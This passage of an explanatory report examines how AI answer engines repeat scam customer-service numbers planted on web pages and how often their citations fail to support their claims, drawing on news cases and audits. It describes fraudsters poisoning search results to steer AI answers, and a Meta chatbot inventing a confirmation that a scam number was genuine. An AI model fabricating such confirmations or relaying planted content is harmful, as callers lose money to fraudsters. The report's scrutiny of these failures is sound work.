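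In the PayBox case, which also involved a line that didn't exist, the obvious remedy was for the model to look things up. For Swiggy, looking things up is what produces the numbers. Callveo, an Indian directory of customer care lines, lists a number on a page titled *Swiggy Refund Pune Customer Care Number* and describes it as verified by its editorial team. The listing may be an honest mistake, or a real company line that doesn't handle refunds. Either way, the page closely matches a search for a Swiggy number because it repeats the words of the question and contains a phone number, which a page explaining that there is no such line would not.

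In September 2026 Swiggy opened a telephone helpline for food safety complaints, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Swiggy Rolls Out Dedicated Helpline to Tackle Food Safety Concerns*. If an answer engine now copies the old warning that every Swiggy number is fake, a customer with spoiled food would get outdated information, even though it comes from the best possible source.

### Planted numbers and the Royal Caribbean case

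A planted number is a phone number that someone falsely lists as a company's on web pages so that search engines and answer engines will repeat it. The person who answers the phone pretends to work for the company and tries to get the caller's money or card details.

The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the best-known case. Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship. When he couldn't find a phone number in the cruise line's app, he searched Google and called the number that he said the AI Overview highlighted. The person who answered knew the prices and pickup locations of shuttles in Venice, explained the fees convincingly, and offered to waive one of them. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. He was bothered by an unfamiliar company name on the charge, and when two more charges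 appeared the next day, he cancelled the card. The charges were reversed.

The newspaper's columnist and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst at the research company Near Media, then found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Rival cruise companies don't share a customer service desk, so any system that compared its own answers should have flagged the repeated number as suspect.

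Google responded that AI Overviews and its search results effectively direct people to official information for common types of searches. It had acted on several of the numbers the newspaper found and was working on broader improvements for "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had used seemed to be gone, and that its answers can take time to update after a site removes abusive content.

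In 2024 Google blamed some absurd overviews on a shortage of good pages. Android Central points out that this explanation doesn't quite fit Royal Caribbean, a well-known company that says it shows its number on its websites, apps and invoices. But Google may still be right about the cause, because Rivlin's search, as the same article gives it, was "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa". That wording is rarer than the company's name, and fewer official pages are likely to match it closely. The explanation is of little help to callers, who don't know which of their phrasings are rare.

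A model is less likely to invent a number for a famous company than for a village clinic, but fraudsters have more to gain from impersonating the company. They target companies with millions of customers, many of them worried about a flight or a bank account. Israeli security researchers detected active campaigns against 374 well-known brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape found scam numbers in the answers of Perplexity, an AI search service, and in AI Overviews.

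More links don't solve this, because all the links in an AI Overview could lead back to the same fraudster. Two pages that independently give the same number are better evidence than one, but fifty pages filled by one person are still one source. Removing pages one at a time also helps less than it should. The researchers in Globes found that archived copies continue to supply the false numbers.

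Google's spam policies forbid all this. They count fake contact information for a business as fraud, and they cover attempts to manipulate AI answers as well as ordinary rankings. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the explicit mention of AI answers to May 2026 and notes that Google was applying existing rules. When the Israeli researchers reported their findings that year, however, Google classed the report as outside the scope of its programme for rewarding people who find security flaws. OpenAI closed it as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Google's reply is less damning than it sounds, since a company can treat something as spam without paying for it as a security flaw. OpenAI's is harder to defend, because people can still call a scam number that appears in only one answer out of five,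 and the variation mainly makes the number harder to catch.

### When generated text becomes a source

Web pages can also contain numbers that a machine made up. In July 2026 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company that a Texas businessman had incorporated. Its website claimed more than 850 employees and oil storage at six hubs around the world. The reporters could find no trace of its executives. They searched for the company's Texas phone numbers and found them listed for a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service in the Dallas area and an OB-GYN office. When they called, those numbers were dead, as were the company's numbers for the Netherlands, Singapore and China.

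The company is legally real, but everything on its website appeared to be fictional. The source code contained a leftover note about requesting a feature "in your next prompt", and the domain registration led to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Google's AI Overview nevertheless described the company as if it were operating, and listed it among "recent notable recipients" of an award that the website claimed. Google replied that there might not be good information to find for such uncommon search terms. Hostinger took the site down, and ProPublica never learned what it was for. A lawyer for the businessman's refinery company said the refinery company had no connection with the site.

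ProPublica does not report that the overview repeated the phone numbers, and nobody has established where the numbers came from. The website builder may have made them up, or someone may have taken them from old listings. If the lines really were dead, the entries for the caterer, the taxi service and the doctor's office were probably out of date as well. But the case shows how easily an invented number could acquire a source. One model makes up a number to fill a space on a contact page, a search engine indexes the page, and a second model retrieves the page, copies the number accurately and links to it. The second system's logs would contain no sign of an error, because it did everything developers ask of a grounded system.

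The argument that links make answers trustworthy assumes that the web is a record independent of the models. That was nearly true when Google launched AI Overviews, but it becomes less true as people publish more generated pages. A reader who clicks through to a generated page is checking model output against more model output.

### Whether to call it hallucination

People disagree about whether an answer engine that repeats a scam number has hallucinated. Some use the word for any plausible but false statement, including a wrong number the model copied from a page. Others use it only for statements the model made up, which excludes copied numbers.

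In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Germain describes getting both companies' systems to repeat a claim he had published himself, that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology reporter. He treats this as a separate problem from chatbots making things up, and the two need different remedies. Training a model to flag uncertain answers does little to prevent copied errors, because a number that several pages state clearly gives the model no reason to be uncertain.

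The argument for the broad definition is that it fits what happens to the caller. The answer engine also changes how the number is presented. A number that one anonymous person gave in a forum post sounds like a fact when it follows the words "Royal Caribbean's customer service number is". Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI Overview that listed a scam number as a key contact for people who wanted to report fraud, next to sound advice. Even if every digit came from a page, the system produced that arrangement, which made the number more believable.

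Both errors can occur in the same conversation. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, discusses a man who found a supposed Facebook support number through a Google search. Fraudsters had supplied the number. The man was suspicious and asked Meta's AI chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot made up a confirmation, replying that the number was genuine and that Meta listed it as a support contact.

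The narrower definition seems better for working out what to fix, but it also makes Google's 2024 assurance less reassuring than it sounds. Google said that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" and show only what top web results back up. Rivlin's experience is consistent with that, because the pages did back up the wrong number.

### Whether ordinary search is any better

Fraudsters were posting false phone numbers online long before AI Overviews existed. Graphika has traced the number in its example to nearly identical scams going back to 2016. Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of Delta Air Lines and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase high in Google's ordinary results, and they were still there 24 hours after she reported them. She also cites a man who lost $100,000 after calling a false Coinbase number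 from a Google listing. Fact Crescendo (2025), a fact-checking site, describes a man from Thane, near Mumbai, who lost 480,000 rupees to a fake airline helpline he found while seeking a refund.

Google's own business listings can also show false numbers. Ovide reports that Blumenthal and his collaborators took three attempts to get a false number onto the listing of a laptop repair business he controls. *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) describes scammers adding images with fake numbers to listings on Google Maps. These cases weaken the argument for a proposal that Blumenthal himself supports, that AI answers should take business numbers only from Google's vetted databases. Doing so could still be a large improvement on using forum posts.

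Ordinary search has the advantage of showing conflicting results together. When Ovide found the false Delta and Coinbase numbers, the correct ones were at the top of the same results. Somebody who sees two different numbers for one airline has a reason to check. Jikguard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses* contrasts a traditional search, which returns many results, most of them legitimate, with an AI answer, which offers one. An answer engine may have processed the conflicting pages too, but the reader sees only the answer it produced.

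The competing results help only if people read them, and often they don't. In 2020 Colorado's attorney general told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that people looking for customer service numbers are in a hurry and scan for the first one they see. He added that Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa could also read out scam numbers. So software could give people a single wrong number, with no other results to compare, well before language models were answering these questions.

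An answer engine could send fewer people to a fraudster than a page of search results does. If one of ten results has a planted number and 1,000 hurried people each pick a result at random, about 100 of them reach the fraudster. An answer engine that read all ten pages and gave the number that nine of them agree on would send nobody there, but if it is fooled, it may send nearly all 1,000. On these assumptions, it does better than the hurried readers as long as it is fooled on fewer than one such search in ten. The threshold would be lower where the official number is at the top of the results, because hurried people mostly pick from the top.

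Reports of individual scams show that answer engines sometimes give out fake numbers, but not how often, so they can't settle whether AI answers mislead people more often than ordinary search results. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports that rate for customer service numbers in AI answers, but a fair comparison would also need the rate for people using ordinary results for the same companies. Until someone measures both, the safest claim is that the two kinds of search draw on the same bad pages, and that ordinary results give a careful reader a better chance of noticing a wrong number. Someone reading an AI Overview can scroll down to those results, while a chatbot user has to run a second search to see them.

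## Why the linked page may not contain the answer

Suppose retrieval found the Quillmere Clinic's contact page and the model copied 555-0142 from it correctly. The caller will get through, but the link beside the number may still lead to the news story about the waiting room, because choosing the link is a separate step. Some systems do it while the model writes the answer, and others do it afterwards. The third premise in the argument for trusting a linked answer, that the link leads to the page the number came from, can therefore be false even when the number is copied correctly.

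### Citing during generation

Here the model writes each source's identifier as part of its answer, as in OpenAI's guide to citations. The clinic's contact page might be document 1, the old directory document 2 and the news story document 3. The model also gets instructions on when to cite them. For example, in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instructed their model to use and cite the document if it was relevant, to answer from memory without a citation if it wasn't, and never to cite information that didn't come from the document.

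The model then writes "The Quillmere Clinic's number is 555-0142". The next token might be a full stop or the bracket that opens a citation. If it is the bracket, the model then writes a document number, and one wrong token can send the reader to the wrong page. For example, a 3 instead of a 1 links to the news story.

Requiring a citation for every sentence can hide where an answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to use only the supplied passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. These rules make citations easy to count, but a model that breaks the first rule and answers from memory is still required to cite a passage.

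### Citing after generation

The alternative is to write the answer first and then look for pages to attach to it. Google's patent *Generative summaries for search results* describes this method. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google filed the patent in March 2023 and received it that September, and that the patent is believed to be behind the Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews.

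In the patent, a language model writes a summary from search results. The system then checks whether one of those documents verifies a portion of the finished summary and, if so, links that portion to the document. A related Google patent application repeats the check for each portion and each candidate document, according to the patent analysis company Patsnap. For the clinic, the system would compare the sentence with the news story, find no number there, then check the contact page and link to that.

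If Google's current system works as the patent describes, the comparison must have failed whenever a link doesn't support its sentence. This could happen with phone numbers because many text-matching systems compare meaning, so they treat a sentence with 555-0124 as almost identical to one with 555-0142. That tolerance is useful for ordinary prose, but the system would need to compare phone numbers digit by digit.

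*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) used four datasets to compare citing sources while generating an answer with adding citations afterwards. On one set of open-ended questions, an advanced method that cited afterwards included 75% of the sources it should have cited, against 37% for one that cited during generation. The first method also had higher citation accuracy, 42% against 21%. On a fact-checking set, citing during generation was more accurate, 94% against 75%, but it included only 27% of the right sources, against 74%. The researchers recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, but the methods they compared differed in more than timing, so the results don't isolate the effect of timing.

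Wallat and colleagues call citations from a later, separate search unfaithful by design, which is true of the systems they describe but not of every system that adds links afterwards. The system in Google's patent checks the same documents the model read, so a link may well lead to the page the model used. *C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on training models to cite, also describes methods meant to produce faithful links by tracing a finished sentence to its sources through signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns.

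### A remembered answer with a related page attached

A model that learned 555-0142 in training may cite the news story for it, even though the story describes the waiting room and doesn't include the number. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports that earlier audits found engines presenting answers without a live web search.

In late 2024, Wallat and colleagues tried to measure how often a model cites a page that it didn't use. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give grounded answers with citations, on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and asked the question again. The stray phrase adds no useful information, so it isn't a good reason to cite the altered passage. If the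 model cites that passage anyway, it is probably matching words rather than recording where its answer came from.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, the small model from the Heath Ledger example. They added a control that the original lacked, checking how often the model would have cited the same passage without the pasted words. These are the results on Natural Questions, which both teams used:

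| Passage that received the pasted words | Command R+ cited it | Qwen2.5-7B cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 11% |
| Relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 57% | 14% |
| Cited in the first answer for something else | 55% | 13% |

The studies found similar rates for unrelated passages, but for the others the rate for Command R+ is about four times as high. Part of the difference arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only the answers in which the original phrase came back, 63% to 70% of the total. Even if the model never cited the altered passage in the remaining answers, its 57% rate would fall only to about 36% to 40%. The procedure may also matter, because Command R+ first wrote its answer without citations and then rewrote it with them, which is close to adding citations afterwards. The 57% is therefore better treated as a result for one model in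 one setup than as a rate for answer engines in general.

The rate also varies with the material. In Khan and Bhuyan's main test, with relevant but uncited passages, the rate was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 3% on a set based on other web text. This is mildly encouraging, because answer engines mostly read web text from outside Wikipedia. But the answers in that set were also longer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the source of the text or the length of the answers explained the lower rate.

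Researchers also tested three models that developers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B to search, using rewards for correct answers. None cited sources more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. The result isn't very surprising, because a model gets the same reward for a correct answer whichever page it cites.

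As Khan and Bhuyan point out, the pasted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may sometimes just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explains the citations. This explanation would be a serious problem for a test with phone numbers. If someone pasted "The Quillmere Clinic's number is 555-0142" into the news story, the story would contain the number and be a reasonable page to cite, which it wouldn't be if they pasted only "Quillmere Clinic".

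Van Dort and Heuss avoided this problem by looking inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether each piece made the model more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence. In their example, the question is about Uganda's capital, and the document includes the statement that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The model's decision to cite depended heavily on the match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question. Its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors.

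This suggests that the model chooses its citation partly through a separate process from the one that produces the answer. If answer engines work the same way, they are likely to wrongly cite pages like the news story about the clinic. The story contains the clinic's name, perhaps several times, so a check that relies on names could easily accept it even though it has no phone number. But this was a small model answering simple questions, and the mechanism explains less in harder cases. When the researchers strengthened the parts of the model they had identified, it recovered more than 90% of the missed citations on the simple questions. On questions that needed several documents, the same change raised the share of fully correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

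### Facts from several pages under one link

A model may write, "The Quillmere Clinic, which has just opened a new waiting room, can be reached on 555-0142", and link the whole sentence to a news story about the waiting room. The sentence contains two atomic claims, which are single assertions that someone can check separately. The story supports the claim about the waiting room, but the phone number came from the clinic's contact page, which the model didn't link to.

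Linked pages often seem to lack the information they are cited for. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected the chat histories of 613 people who used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, including the search results behind the answers. They also ran 1,000 of the prompts through the companies' models. An automated judge, which agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time, checked individual claims in the answers against the pages. The links directly after claims supported 30% to 46% of them, depending on the system. Links elsewhere in the answer supported many of the others. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer did not cite.

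These figures show where a reader could find the evidence, which isn't always where the model got the claim. Several pages may state the same fact, and the model may have learned it in training. Still, a reader who opens the link beside a number and doesn't find the number there will reasonably conclude that it has no source, even if the system retrieved a page that confirms it.

A link can also be too broad to be very useful. Google Cloud's *Get search summaries (Legacy)* explains that citations refer to either short chunks of text or whole documents, depending on a developer's settings. A citation of a 40-page patient handbook may support the clinic's number, but few callers will read as far as page 31 to find it.

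Adding more links doesn't necessarily help, because a long list of links isn't evidence that the model relied on all of them. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) counted an average of about 7 citations per prompt for ChatGPT, 12 for Google and 16 for Perplexity. They also estimated how much each cited page shaped the answer, using measures such as shared wording and how early and how often the answer cited it. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27 out of 1, and those cited by Google and Perplexity averaged about 0.06. The score is only a rough guide, because a page can share wording with the answer even if the model didn't use it. An answer that draws on more pages may also use less of each.

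### Links to a front page

Sometimes a link goes to the front page of the right website instead of the page with the answer. The Quillmere Clinic's front page might have a photograph and a booking button, with the phone number two clicks away, so the site supports the answer but the linked page doesn't. A reader willing to look can still find the number on a small site like this. On a railway company's site, they may find a dozen numbers, none of them the one in the answer, and not know which to call.

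Models that write web addresses from memory are likely to make this mistake. A well-known site's main address appears many times in training data, but the rest of its contact page's address is nearly as arbitrary as a phone number. Amani and colleagues found that the addresses chatbots cited from outside their search results belonged to more popular sites than the search results did overall. That fits the explanation, though it doesn't show that the links led to front pages.

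Many sites also redirect visitors to the front page when the page they request doesn't exist. A dead or invented address can therefore look like an ordinary link to the front page, and an automated checker that only tests whether a page loads will count it as working.

### Pages that changed

Search systems often work from stored copies of pages. Suppose the stored copy of the clinic's contact page dates from before the move and still lists 555-0187. The model copies that number and links to the page, which now lists 555-0142. The answer is wrong even though the model cited its source accurately. As the argument for linked answers assumes, readers can find the right number through the link, but only if they click it.

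Readers can't check an answer against a page that has disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses that several AI systems cited. About 5% to 7% of the addresses had once existed but no longer worked for two Claude models and for OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report. The researchers take this as a sign that the systems had really searched the web, using a partly outdated index.

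The model and the reader may also see different things on a page that hasn't changed. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models answering research questions often cited papers whose details they couldn't check, because the papers were PDFs that the models couldn't open directly from the links. If a clinic publishes its number only in a PDF leaflet, a model might find the leaflet's title, supply a number from memory and cite the leaflet without having read it.

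### Addresses that never existed

A model can invent a web address in the same way as a phone number. If the clinic's contact page has an address ending in "find-us", the model might write the more common "contact-us" instead. This can happen when the model writes out the address itself. If it writes only a document number and software supplies the address, the address will be wrong only if the retrieved one was.

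Rao and colleagues looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to tell invented addresses from ones that had stopped working. They classed an address as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. Across ten systems, 5% to 18% of cited addresses didn't work, and 3% to 13% of all cited addresses appeared to be invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest of that second rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent had the highest. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy.

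In a second test, on expert questions in 32 fields, 8.2% of about 168,000 addresses didn't work. On healthcare questions, the rate ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Systems that cited more pages weren't more reliable. Gemini's deep research agent averaged 113 addresses per question in the first test and had the worst record of the ten.

Rao and colleagues describe their estimates of invented addresses as lower bounds, which seems too confident. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so some real pages missing from it will be counted as invented. Amani and colleagues used a similar test, which classed some addresses as invented even though search tools had returned them. A search tool shouldn't return a page that never existed, so at least some of these were probably real pages that the archive had missed.

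With that caveat, Amani and colleagues classed only 1% to 2% of cited addresses as invented. Newer models also seem to cite fewer addresses that didn't come from their search results. The share was about 7% for GPT-4o and 0.1% for GPT-5.2. Model age doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share for GPT-5 mini was about 8%.

Invented web addresses are probably the least harmful of these failures, because a reader who reaches an error page knows that something is wrong. An invented domain name is more dangerous, because a fraudster could register it and post a false number there. Fixing invented addresses can make answers look more trustworthy than they are. On Fan and colleagues' research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a nonexistent or incorrect reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5. But even with search, the cited source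 did not support 52% of GPT-5.2's claims and 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Research papers are much harder than phone numbers, so those rates don't apply to questions about clinics. The pattern might, however, since it is easier to make sure that a page exists than that it contains the answer.

### Different links for the same question

Someone who tests an answer engine once may not see the links that the next user gets. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeatedly sent the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini. He ran one series daily for nine days and another at ten-minute intervals. The cited sources varied substantially, but the contents of the cited pages were largely stable over time, so most of the variation came from the engines. The model's wording is partly random, and retrieval can also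 return different pages each time.

The variation is large enough to mislead people who measure it. In one batch of 200 queries about running gear, the technology site Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations, and the magazine Runner's World about 6%. The plausible ranges overlapped (5.5% to 12.5% and 4% to 8%), so the batch was too small to show which site SearchGPT cited more often. Sielinski wrote the study for marketers who want to know how visible their sites are, and it doesn't measure how often the link for a particular phone number changes.

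Suppose an engine links to the clinic's contact page in four answers out of five and to the news story in the rest. Someone who tests it three times has about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of never seeing the bad link. If a user complains about that link, it may be as hard to reproduce as the scam numbers that Israeli researchers reported to OpenAI.

### Whether a supporting link is enough

If the model gives the caller 555-0142 from memory and links to the clinic's contact page, which it didn't use, Wallat and colleagues would count this as a defect. They argue that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation. Khan and Bhuyan go further, writing that unfaithful citation "defeats exactly the check a careful reader would run".

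That seems too strong for somebody who only wants to reach the clinic. The contact page shows the caller whether the clinic gives this number as its own, wherever the model got it, so leaving out the link would make the caller worse off. A receptionist who remembers a number and then finds the web page that confirms it is being careful, not dishonest. However, a page is a weaker check if a model wrote it. Using a detection tool, Allaham and Diakopoulos classed about 16% of the sources that four answer engines cited as AI-generated.

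The comparison with the receptionist also depends on what happens when memory is wrong. Suppose the model's answer is 555-0187, the clinic's old number. If the system looks only for a page with that number, it will find the old directory and link to it. The link supports the answer, but the caller reaches the wrong person. A careful receptionist would look up the clinic's own page, see 555-0142 and correct the number. Finding a page afterwards is a check only if the system can change its answer when a better page contradicts it.

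Faithfulness matters most to anyone who needs to predict how a system will behave. Two answer engines could both give the right number for 1,000 clinics, each with a link to the clinic's contact page. The first copies the numbers from those pages, while the second generates them from what its model learned in training and finds the pages afterwards. An audit of whether the links support the answers would give both a perfect score. If 50 of the clinics then change their numbers and update their pages, the first engine will be right again as soon as it retrieves the new versions, but the second may go on giving the old numbers until its developer retrains the model.

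## How often answers go beyond their sources

An auditor can check how well an answer engine's links support its answers by counting how many statements have a link that backs them up, or how many links back up the statement they follow. An engine can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Counting statements and counting links

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, named these measures citation recall and citation precision:

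citation recall = statements that their links fully support / statements that need support

citation precision = links that support their statement / all links

Their rules require support for almost every statement about the world, including "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. The main exceptions are an engine's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

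Suppose an answer engine describes the Quillmere Clinic in four sentences:

| Sentence | Links after it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Quillmere Clinic's number is 555-0142. | Contact page, news story | Contact page only |
| It has opened a new waiting room. | News story | News story |
| It is open on Saturday mornings. | None | None |
| New patients can register online. | None | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Two of the three links support the sentence they follow, so citation precision is 67%. An engine could raise its recall by attaching every page on the web to every sentence, but its precision would then be very low. Liu and colleagues also combine recall and precision into a single score, the harmonic mean, which is 57% here.

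Sentences with more than one fact need an extra rule. The earlier sentence, for example, mentioned both the clinic's new waiting room and its phone number. If the engine links it to both the news story and the contact page, each page supports half of the sentence, and both links count as good because together they support all of it. If the engine links only to the news story, the sentence fails on recall and the link fails on precision, even though the page supports half of the sentence. Precision is (F + P)/N, where N is the number of links and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P is the number that support part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's links together support all of it and none does so alone.

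Neither measure tests whether an answer is true, so an answer that gives the clinic's old number and links to the old directory scores 100% on both. Both measures also give every statement equal weight. A ten-sentence answer with 90% recall has one unsupported sentence, which may be the one with the phone number.

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) in early 2023, and 34 human annotators judged the answers. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity, and precision from 64% for YouChat to 90% for Bing Chat.

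Those figures are old, but one pattern in them is relevant to phone numbers. Recall was 63% for questions with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44% for open-ended essay questions. The researchers suspect that engines add unsupported statements when the pages they retrieve don't answer the question directly. A phone number is a very short answer, so it should be one of the easier cases, as long as the engine retrieves a page that contains the number.

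They also found that engines with more accurate links tended to be rated less helpful, apparently because they copied their sources closely. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat instead copied statements about biological evolution, which its links fully supported. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, and someone looking for a phone number needs it copied exactly.

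A much larger sample of links suggests that the problem persists. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask and answer specialist questions. An automated judge scored 761,495 citations from 1 to 5 for how well each sentence reflected the page it linked to. It gave 30.6% a 1 or a 2, which the researchers count as failures. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. Most pages either fully supported the sentence or didn't support it at all.

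With a failure rate of 30.6%, about 69% of links were in order, compared with 74.5% in 2023. This doesn't show that links have got worse, because the questions were specialised, the scoring was different and the researchers could download only 58% of the distinct pages. But if three years of better models had fixed the links, we would expect a higher figure.

### More accurate answers with weaker links

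AI Overviews have had two large audits in 2026. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, did the first at the request of The New York Times. It tested Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, the set that Kalai and colleagues used to study guessing. Google used Gemini 2 for the hardest questions in the first round and had moved to Gemini 3 by the second.

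The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the share of Google's answers that were correct rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, which made the answers harder to check. By these figures, about 54% of all answers were both correct and fully supported in October (0.85 × 0.63), and about 40% were in February (0.91 × 0.44). Oumi's own figure for February is 39%.

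An overview counted as correct if it got the answer to the question right, but it counted as fully supported only if its sources backed every claim, including details nobody had asked for. The 56% would therefore include an overview that gives the right number for a clinic and links to a page with that number, but adds an unsupported remark about parking. So the figure doesn't show how often readers were unable to confirm the main answer.

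Accuracy can rise while support falls for at least two reasons. A model that has learned more in training can answer more questions from memory and attach whatever pages retrieval brought back, which would produce both changes. A model that writes longer overviews also has more chances to include an unsupported detail. Oumi gives no figures for overview length, so its audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

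A careful reader could have caught some of the errors, at least in part. One overview gave 1987 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, which opened in 1986. Its three links led to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact about the date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Another overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member.

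Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, pointed out that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and added, "It doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google." These errors affect the 91% figure more than the 56% figure, because the test for support compares an overview with its linked pages and uses the answer key only to decide which answers count as correct. Google prefers a smaller version of SimpleQA that it has checked. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three points of each other, so correcting the key would probably not change the results much.

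The objection about real searches is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* says that OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one model had got wrong, and meant them for models without web access. They are harder than most Google searches. The Decoder also notes that nobody tested whether the same people would have done better with ordinary search results. On the other hand, the Times reports that Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time in Google's own testing of the model. If that test is comparable, retrieval removed about two thirds of the errors.

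### Claims checked one at a time

Xu and colleagues avoided the objection about real searches by using trending ones, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews. They could check 7,491 of these. A language model from xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, first split each overview into atomic claims. The model then received the main text of the pages that the overview linked to, and gave each claim one of five labels:

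| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | A page supports it in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The linked pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A linked page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No linked page mentions it | 7.0% |

The ambiguous, incorrect and omitted claims make up the 11.0% that count as unsupported. The linked pages didn't mention 7.0% of claims, and they contradicted or had conflicting evidence on about 4.1%. One overview described Artemis II as a mission to orbit the Moon, but according to a linked page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another listed Coachella festival tickets as on sale at AXS, a ticket seller that none of the linked pages mentioned.

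The label "vague" can reasonably describe how a source supports most prose, but not how it supports a phone number. A page that tells patients to ring the clinic without giving the number doesn't help a caller.

Two graduate students, one of them the study's first author, checked the model's work. In 100 overviews, 24 of the 1,379 claims it had extracted were faulty, and it had missed 273 facts, or about one in six. Nobody knows whether the missed facts had support. The annotators also checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had rated the claim as better supported than the annotators did, so it had not marked any supported claim in the sample as incorrect or omitted.

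This is a good result for the audit, but 20 verdicts per label is a small sample. One "clear" verdict and one "vague" verdict were wrong, which is 5% of each. If both of those claims lacked support, and so did 5% of all 87,204 claims that passed, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15%. Two errors are far too few to estimate that rate with any confidence.

Other features of the method raise the rate. The researchers couldn't read pages on Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, so claims from those pages would look unsupported. Even if those pages supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that linked to them, about 5.3% of all claims would still be unsupported.

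Pages also changed before the researchers read them. On climate searches, which were mostly about the weather, only 48% of claims had support, because Google was showing current temperatures from a data feed and the linked forecasts had since changed. A correct phone number could also lack support, if an overview took it from a clinic's Google business profile and linked to a page that didn't list it.

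Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of an overview's sources is largely independent of how faithfully its claims follow them, although they don't give a correlation. They rated websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites that overviews linked to averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary results on the first page, though the top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the sites in the overviews. If Xu and colleagues are right, sending a model to better websites won't by itself make its claims more faithful to those websites.

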